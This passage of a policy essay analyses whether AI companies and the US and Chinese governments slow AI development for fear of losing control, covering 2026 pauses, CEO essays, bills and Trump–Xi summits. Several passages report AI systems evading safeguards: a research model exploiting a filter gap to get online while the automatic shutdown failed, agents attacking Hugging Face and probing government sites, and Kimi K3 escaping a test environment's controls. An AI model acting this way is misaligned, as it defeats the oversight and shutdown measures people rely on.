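OpenAI had a second reason to slow down in August. On August 7, it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). In OpenAI's framework, a model at this level could attack well-defended systems without human help. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, cites both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

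OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Some of this work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, adds that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI also accepted a continuing demand on its computing power, estimating that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much as the work being monitored.

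Altman said that the industry would eventually need common safety standards, and that OpenAI would act alone until the industry had them. He did not make the pause conditional on anyone else.

The new safeguards failed within weeks. On September 20 a research model found a gap in the filter that was keeping it offline, and used the gap to ask an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

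OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped. The company said it would resume the suspended work when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to have to pause again. In October it stopped giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

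These pauses are only moderate evidence of a risk discount, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers has to fix the problem whether or not it worries about superintelligence. But OpenAI did more than the fix required. It stopped its other top models and discarded a partly trained one, when it could have repaired the filter and carried on with the same model.

### Anthropic waits without an accident

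In his essay of September 12, Amodei asked for little unilateral sacrifice. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that coordinating the pace of progress would let companies do safety work without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead. Altman agreed the same day and also promised to give evaluators access.

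Evaluators cost little, and without them outsiders have to take a company's word that it has slowed down. Amodei calls using evaluators the key to verifying any later promise. Anthropic has since begun working with them.

By November 30 Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to at least January. It wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers, to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had moved earlier.

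Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also didn't wait for its rivals, none of which matched the delay. Only a day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model's abilities. Anthropic's decision is therefore the best evidence so far that a leading developer applies a risk discount.

Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, and this delayed some launches. These delays could cost the company more revenue than the training delay, but they were a response to people misusing AI, so they are weaker evidence that the risk of losing control reduces the incentive to win.

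OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, support continuing to build smarter AI but want limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, as quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

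That statement implies a much weaker incentive to win, but the essay proposes standards for all frontier developers to share and did not announce a new delay at OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*, Altman had also told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they can make an extremely strong case for human control. A promise to defer training would be more credible if OpenAI let someone else judge whether its case was strong enough.

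### How much six weeks costs

Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his remark that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead.

The true cost is probably much smaller, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive:

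| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week wait before pretraining | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model in research, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, which made the headlines. Even so, the 14-day wait could slow Anthropic considerably more, because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and would have to keep it up during the period when a faster rival would be most frightening.

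Six weeks is also only about a fifth of the six and a half months of extra safety work that the project in the running example needed to break even. Even this comparison overstates the delay's value, because the time helps only if researchers use it for safety work and capabilities do not advance meanwhile.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed to reduce the risks of AI. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" by making the right choices, and rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether. Lifland expects that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China were determined to race, he would resume research as slowly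 as possible without losing.

If Amodei is right that careful work can quickly bring π, the probability of keeping control of AI, close to 1, the risk may justify only a modest delay. Lifland's view implies that Anthropic has barely begun to account for the risk. But Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Other reasons to slow down

Companies can have several motives at once, and outsiders see only the result. The critics' explanations fit some of the steps better than others.

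**Pressure from employees.** The July statement showed that many of the people building AI wanted a slower pace, and Amodei's September essay came days after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest. Such people are hard to replace. In his November essay, Amodei says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies often then become more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Some practices that look like sacrifices therefore benefit the company by attracting better recruits. But employees who would leave over the danger value winning less because of it, and the company risks losing them if it ignores the danger.

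**Pressure from Congress.** TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate when OpenAI slowed down in August. The Hugging Face attack also led to a Senate investigation. Lawmakers' anger could explain why OpenAI announced its pauses so publicly, and a company expecting new rules might slow down early to influence them. Political pressure explains OpenAI's response to the September escape less well, since the company had to deal with a broken shutdown system whatever Congress thought.

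Fear of lawsuits probably contributed to OpenAI's pauses, since developers can expect to be sued if their agents hack someone. That fear explains Amodei's conduct less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him arguing that obeying new AI laws should not protect companies from liability. A chief executive whose main worry was lawsuits would want that protection. Calling for a joint slowdown also helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors that agree to hold back a product can break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants government support for coordination.

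**Market position.** The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei "makes the case to stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports this charge and some of Anthropic's demands, including blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China and passing a law that allows the government to block unsafe models. A company that is ahead benefits from rules that slow everyone equally, and benefits more if the rules slow its rivals more. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but he sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, so he is hardly neutral.

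Palihapitiya's argument fits the proposed laws much better than it fits the delays. Anthropic's wait did not hold back anyone else. OpenAI was behind commercially when it paused in August. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and its investors were already disappointed. But a struggling company could use safety to excuse a training run that had gone badly, as some Chinese internet users suggested at the time.

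A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raises a similar doubt about Anthropic. If the company had just finished pretraining a set of models, it might have planned to spend the next six weeks refining them anyway, so the delay would not set it back. Another commenter replies that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

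Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the Race to the Top, which encourages others to race too. Amodei acknowledges this tension, saying that being in the lead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

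A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, explains why a company might sincerely fear catastrophe and still refuse to stop alone. It might see an 80% chance that things go well if it builds the technology quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. The earlier example used the same control probabilities, and in it no catastrophe was large enough to deter once r passed 0.5. Small delays make sense for such a company as long as it keeps the lead. This account fits Anthropic's behavior better than a purely cynical or purely altruistic one does.

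### The view from China

Chinese developers have made some of the same promises. Beijing-based Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. This promise does not restrict a company until it reaches a threshold. Alibaba is investing in its roadmap to superintelligence, which is a much larger commitment to advancing AI than such promises are to limiting it.

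The Chinese press was suspicious of OpenAI's August pause. In *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), the financial news agency 财联社 called such announcements the latest fashion among American AI companies for showing off their models' capabilities. 刘 reported complaints that OpenAI's safety work was a black box, and asked whether any company would really delay for a risk it could not quantify while its competitors sped up. Journalists do not speak for Chinese developers, but a developer who shared their suspicion would see no reason to think that the Americans had slowed down, and so no reason to slow down itself.

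Chinese companies may also have had less reason to pause so far. If they are 6 to 12 months behind, they will not have models like those that attacked Hugging Face until sometime between January and July 2027. What they do then will be better evidence of how they weigh the risk than their conduct in 2026.

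## What the United States and China have done

Governments can give up far more in an AI race than any company can. They can limit training by every developer on their territory, let a rival's inspectors into data centres, or sell the rival the chips it lacks. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had responded to the risk of losing control of AI by limiting training or accepting inspections. But their leaders had spoken publicly about the risk, and the two governments had begun discussing it with each other.

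### From "hoax" to "joint guardrails"

President Donald Trump played down the danger of AI in September 2026. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, according to ABC News. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Ten days later, hours before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his administration's new name for AI, "exactly where it is". He also claimed that China took the same position and said, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

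Trump's tone then softened. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). Its advice is therefore due around the start of February 2027. In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

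On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A day later he announced that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes that promise and Trump's admission that superintelligence "may be too super".

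None of these statements required anyone to give anything up, and "guardrail" can mean almost any rule. When reporters asked Trump in May which guardrails he had discussed with Xi, he answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The condition he attached in November is more informative. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to accept any guardrails, so Trump had apparently moved away from that view. But he would accept only guardrails that reduced the American lead very little, which implies a small risk discount at most.

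### Chips and bills

Washington has used its power over AI mainly to slow China. Its export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of Chinese data centres, but in May 2026 it cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. Under the terms, an American laboratory had to check each shipment, buyers had to certify that they would not put the chips to military use, and Nvidia's sales to China could not exceed half its sales in the United States. No H200 had reached these buyers when Trump left Beijing that month. In November the two sides were still arguing over AI chips and export controls, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

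The government offered to give up part of its lead by clearing the sales, but not because of the risk of losing control. According to The Next Web, the administration argued that the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips and that selling it keeps revenue and jobs in America. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, objected that the sales would threaten "our lead in the AI race".

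Export controls could in theory give American developers more time to work on safety before a Chinese rival can deploy, if a shortage of chips holds China back. The American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, might be just long enough for the extra safety work needed in the running example. But the government has not required any company to use the lead for safety work, and a Chinese official could reasonably see the controls as a sign that the United States intends to win.

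Members of Congress have proposed to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
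- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly allow the government to control the pace of AI development. Requiring approval before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not apply until mid-2028.

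None of the three is law, and for now the White House relies on companies' promises. On September 29 it secured a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### How China prepares for losing control

Chinese regulators began planning for a loss of control well before Trump called the danger a hoax. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this planning to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Its drafters would not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. A new version a year later added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence.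 An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the framework's new principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

Xi has expressed a milder version of this concern in his own speeches. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Chen (2026) quotes the speech at length in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, an article from the Party newspaper People's Daily. The article also describes China's plan to speed up breakthroughs in basic AI theory, core technology and chips by 2030, so Xi's idea of keeping AI under control evidently does not include building it more slowly.

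*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on the Hugging Face attack, draws the same distinction. Zhong accepts that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk, and cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20%. But Zhong argues that China must "by no means" respond by refusing to develop AI, and should instead speed up AI governance. Zhong also argues that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety and is partly to blame for the attack.

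Zhong thinks the United States is unlikely to keep control of AI. A Chinese leader who shared that belief would see extra value in winning the race, which Tan calls a saviour premium. The belief has looked less secure since August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a British government test environment.

China has issued some rules that sound binding but do little to slow its developers in the race. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should have the final decision. Developers would need to do much of this anyway to sell their products. The rules do not limit training, and China has not proposed to place independent monitors inside its companies. The Straits Times reports that the Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed Anthropic's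 call to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic.

### The warning in Qiushi

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published the strongest Chinese warning so far. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human restraint. Qing warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major risks to human survival could even emerge, which no country can manage alone.

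That passage is one sentence in a long article, and Qing gives more space to deepfakes, cyberattacks, slow international negotiations and poor countries' lack of computing power. Qing blames an unnamed country, plainly the United States, for repeated export controls and for the falling trust that blocks cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessments.

Qing's remedies are also much weaker than the warning. They include safety red lines, monitoring and emergency response, but also room for industry to experiment. Because the major powers are unlikely to agree on everything soon, Qing would start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The article contains no proposal to slow development, limit training or let other countries verify what China is doing, so China could follow all of its recommendations without giving up anything in the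 race.

It is unclear how closely the article reflects policy. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy quoted by jacquesthibs, considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers interpret the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

The text supports a cautious reading. Qing credits Xi with the general approach and repeats much of his July speech almost word for word, including the call to keep AI under human control, but does not credit him with the sentence about human survival. The technical regulator's framework and the commentary on it had already described a sudden leap in intelligence and a threat to survival, so Qing's article brought an existing worry into the Party's main theoretical journal.

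The sentence was probably deliberate, since Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version published on the journal's website on November 27, repeats it in full. However, the same two editors worked on that version and on Zhong's July commentary, so the repetition may reflect a few people's interest in the subject. The article is good evidence that an official can now discuss extinction openly in China, but weak evidence that Xi fears it.

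### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their governments described the results differently:

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The leaders talked about "possibly working together" on guardrails | The leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with its next exchange by November, a channel for incidents, and a shared name for the technology | A first dialogue had taken place, and there would be a channel for incidents |
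| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | The two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

The two governments signed nothing on AI in Beijing. The Chinese account in the table comes from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. American officials said only that they were considering regular talks. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, promised a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and others outside government from exploiting the most powerful models. Because the protocol would address misuse, both governments could support it without questioning their own plans.

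*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) also reports that Bessent attributed China's willingness to talk to the US lead, saying there would be no discussions if China were ahead. He called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and said the country would write its own practices and values into the rules and roll them out to the world.

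The September summit produced more. Days before it, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this round of talks the first dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House did not define an incident or say what each side would have to report.

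CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said that both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected Trump's choice. Chinese officials kept using "artificial intelligence". The name matters little, but the difference is a reason for caution about any agreement that only one side has described.

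Two such agreements followed in Shenzhen. Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But the official Chinese record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither this understanding nor joint guardrails. It reports Xi's call for more communication and coordination on AI safety, but no reply from Trump on the subject. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

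It is unclear whether the dialogue met again by November, as the White House had promised. Xinhua mentions no session, and Trump and Bessent talked about guardrails and military decisions when they listed what they had achieved. The leaders may have counted their own conversation as the exchange. A working session of specialists would have been better evidence that the dialogue exists outside the summits.

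### Whether the talks have steadied the rivalry

None of the announced agreements limits AI training or includes ways to verify such limits. If shared fear of losing control were stabilizing the rivalry, each government should feel less need to be first and might accept such measures. A country could keep a person involved in every military decision, report every incident and still build superintelligence as fast as possible.

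The White House has also resisted going much further. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That week, Amodei had asked the UN Security Council to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems that let governments verify each other's promises. The dialogue has not produced any small agreements of this kind.

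The incident channel could still prevent a war. The players' response in RAND's Robot Insurgency game depended on whom they blamed, so a quick message from China that its own AI agents had escaped might keep a real American president from retaliating. But a government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack would also have reason to send that message, so it would need to include evidence that the other side can check. The channel also does little to reduce the first-mover incentive, because it deals with what happens after an accident.

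The leaders' public statements may have made restraint harder. In an earlier example of a trust dilemma, each side needed to be 75% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. In September Xi said that AI must always stay "under human control", while Trump dismissed the danger and claimed that China shared his position. Xi could hardly have been 75% sure that a president who called the risk a hoax would hold back because of it, however worried Xi himself was. Trump's softer words in November should have raised Xi's confidence a little.

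Analysts who see the beginning of cooperation point to the new channels. Analysts at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote after the Beijing summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising", and that the meeting had made dialogue on AI more practical. The analysts CBS News quotes saw no major breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The title of an Atlantic Council article from the same month, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), continues "Don't count them out either".

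Others think the rivalry continues despite the talks. After the Beijing talks, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition "remains unchanged" and that future talks would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

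The record supports both groups. Between May and September, the two governments moved from vague talk to a named dialogue and an emergency channel, which is quick for rivals. But they competed as before. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of the summit, Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure.

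### Why both governments keep racing

Three explanations could account for this. Leaders may think the risk is small, they may expect the rival to deploy whatever they do, or they may fear a rival's controlled victory more than an accident. To compare them, start with a leader in the running example who sees a 20% risk of losing control and a 20% chance that the rival deploys, and who would lose nothing from a rival's controlled victory. This leader's first-mover incentive is −10, so holding back is better. Changing any one of these three beliefs is enough to make the leader race:

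| What the leader believes | First-mover incentive | If the rival has verifiably stopped | If the rival is certain to keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original beliefs | −10 | −30 | −30 |
| The risk is only 2% | 80 | 78 | 78 |
| The rival is 90% likely to deploy | 60 | −30 | −30 |
| A controlled rival victory would cost 200 | 22 | −30 | 10 |

A leader who thinks the risk is small would keep racing even if the rival stopped. One who expects the rival to deploy would welcome verification and want to make the rival's system safer. A leader who fears defeat would stop only if about 88% sure that the rival would stop too, compared with 70% for a leader who loses nothing from defeat. Safety research alone would not satisfy the leader who fears defeat, because a rival with a safe system would still win.

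**The governments may think the risk is small.** This explanation fits Trump's remarks in September best. It also fits the refusal to consider international control and the chip sales, which are hard to reconcile with a strong fear of a Chinese victory. It fits less well after November, when Trump accepted guardrails in principle. For China, it conflicts with the regulators' framework and with *Qiushi*, unless officials regard the danger as remote. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take artificial general intelligence seriously but not superintelligence. If the Chinese government thinks the same way, it would expect both a smaller prize and a smaller catastrophe than American developers do.

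**The rival will deploy anyway.** Bessent's remark reflects this belief. If China would stop talking once it was ahead, then it is interested in guardrails because it is behind, and an American pause would only help it catch up. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators made nearly the same argument about Washington. They thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage. Each side can therefore take the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness, when the other might be afraid of losing control of AI.

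But governments racing only for this reason should be eager to verify each other's restraint, and neither the United States nor China has made verification a central demand. They may think it is impossible, or worry that asking for it would look weak, just as American officials once worried about showing fear of nuclear winter.

**Both governments may think defeat is worse than an accident.** Bessent's insistence on keeping the lead, the controls on Nvidia's best chips, and Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind all fit this explanation. On the Chinese side, Chen Yixin warned about what capable American models could do to China's infrastructure, and the experts surveyed at Tsinghua ranked American containment among the top three external risks. Officials in either country could take the danger of losing control seriously, even believe everything in the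 *Qiushi* article, and still conclude that waiting is worse.

US public statements in September 2026 were consistent with leaders thinking the risk was small. By November, they fit a mixture of fear that the rival would be reckless and fear that it would win. The Chinese evidence points more towards fear of defeat, but Chinese leaders reveal less about their reasoning. Either government could clear up much of the doubt about its motives by offering to stop if the other verifiably did the same, because a leader who feared the rival's recklessness or victory would have good reason to make that offer, while one who thought the risk was small would have none.
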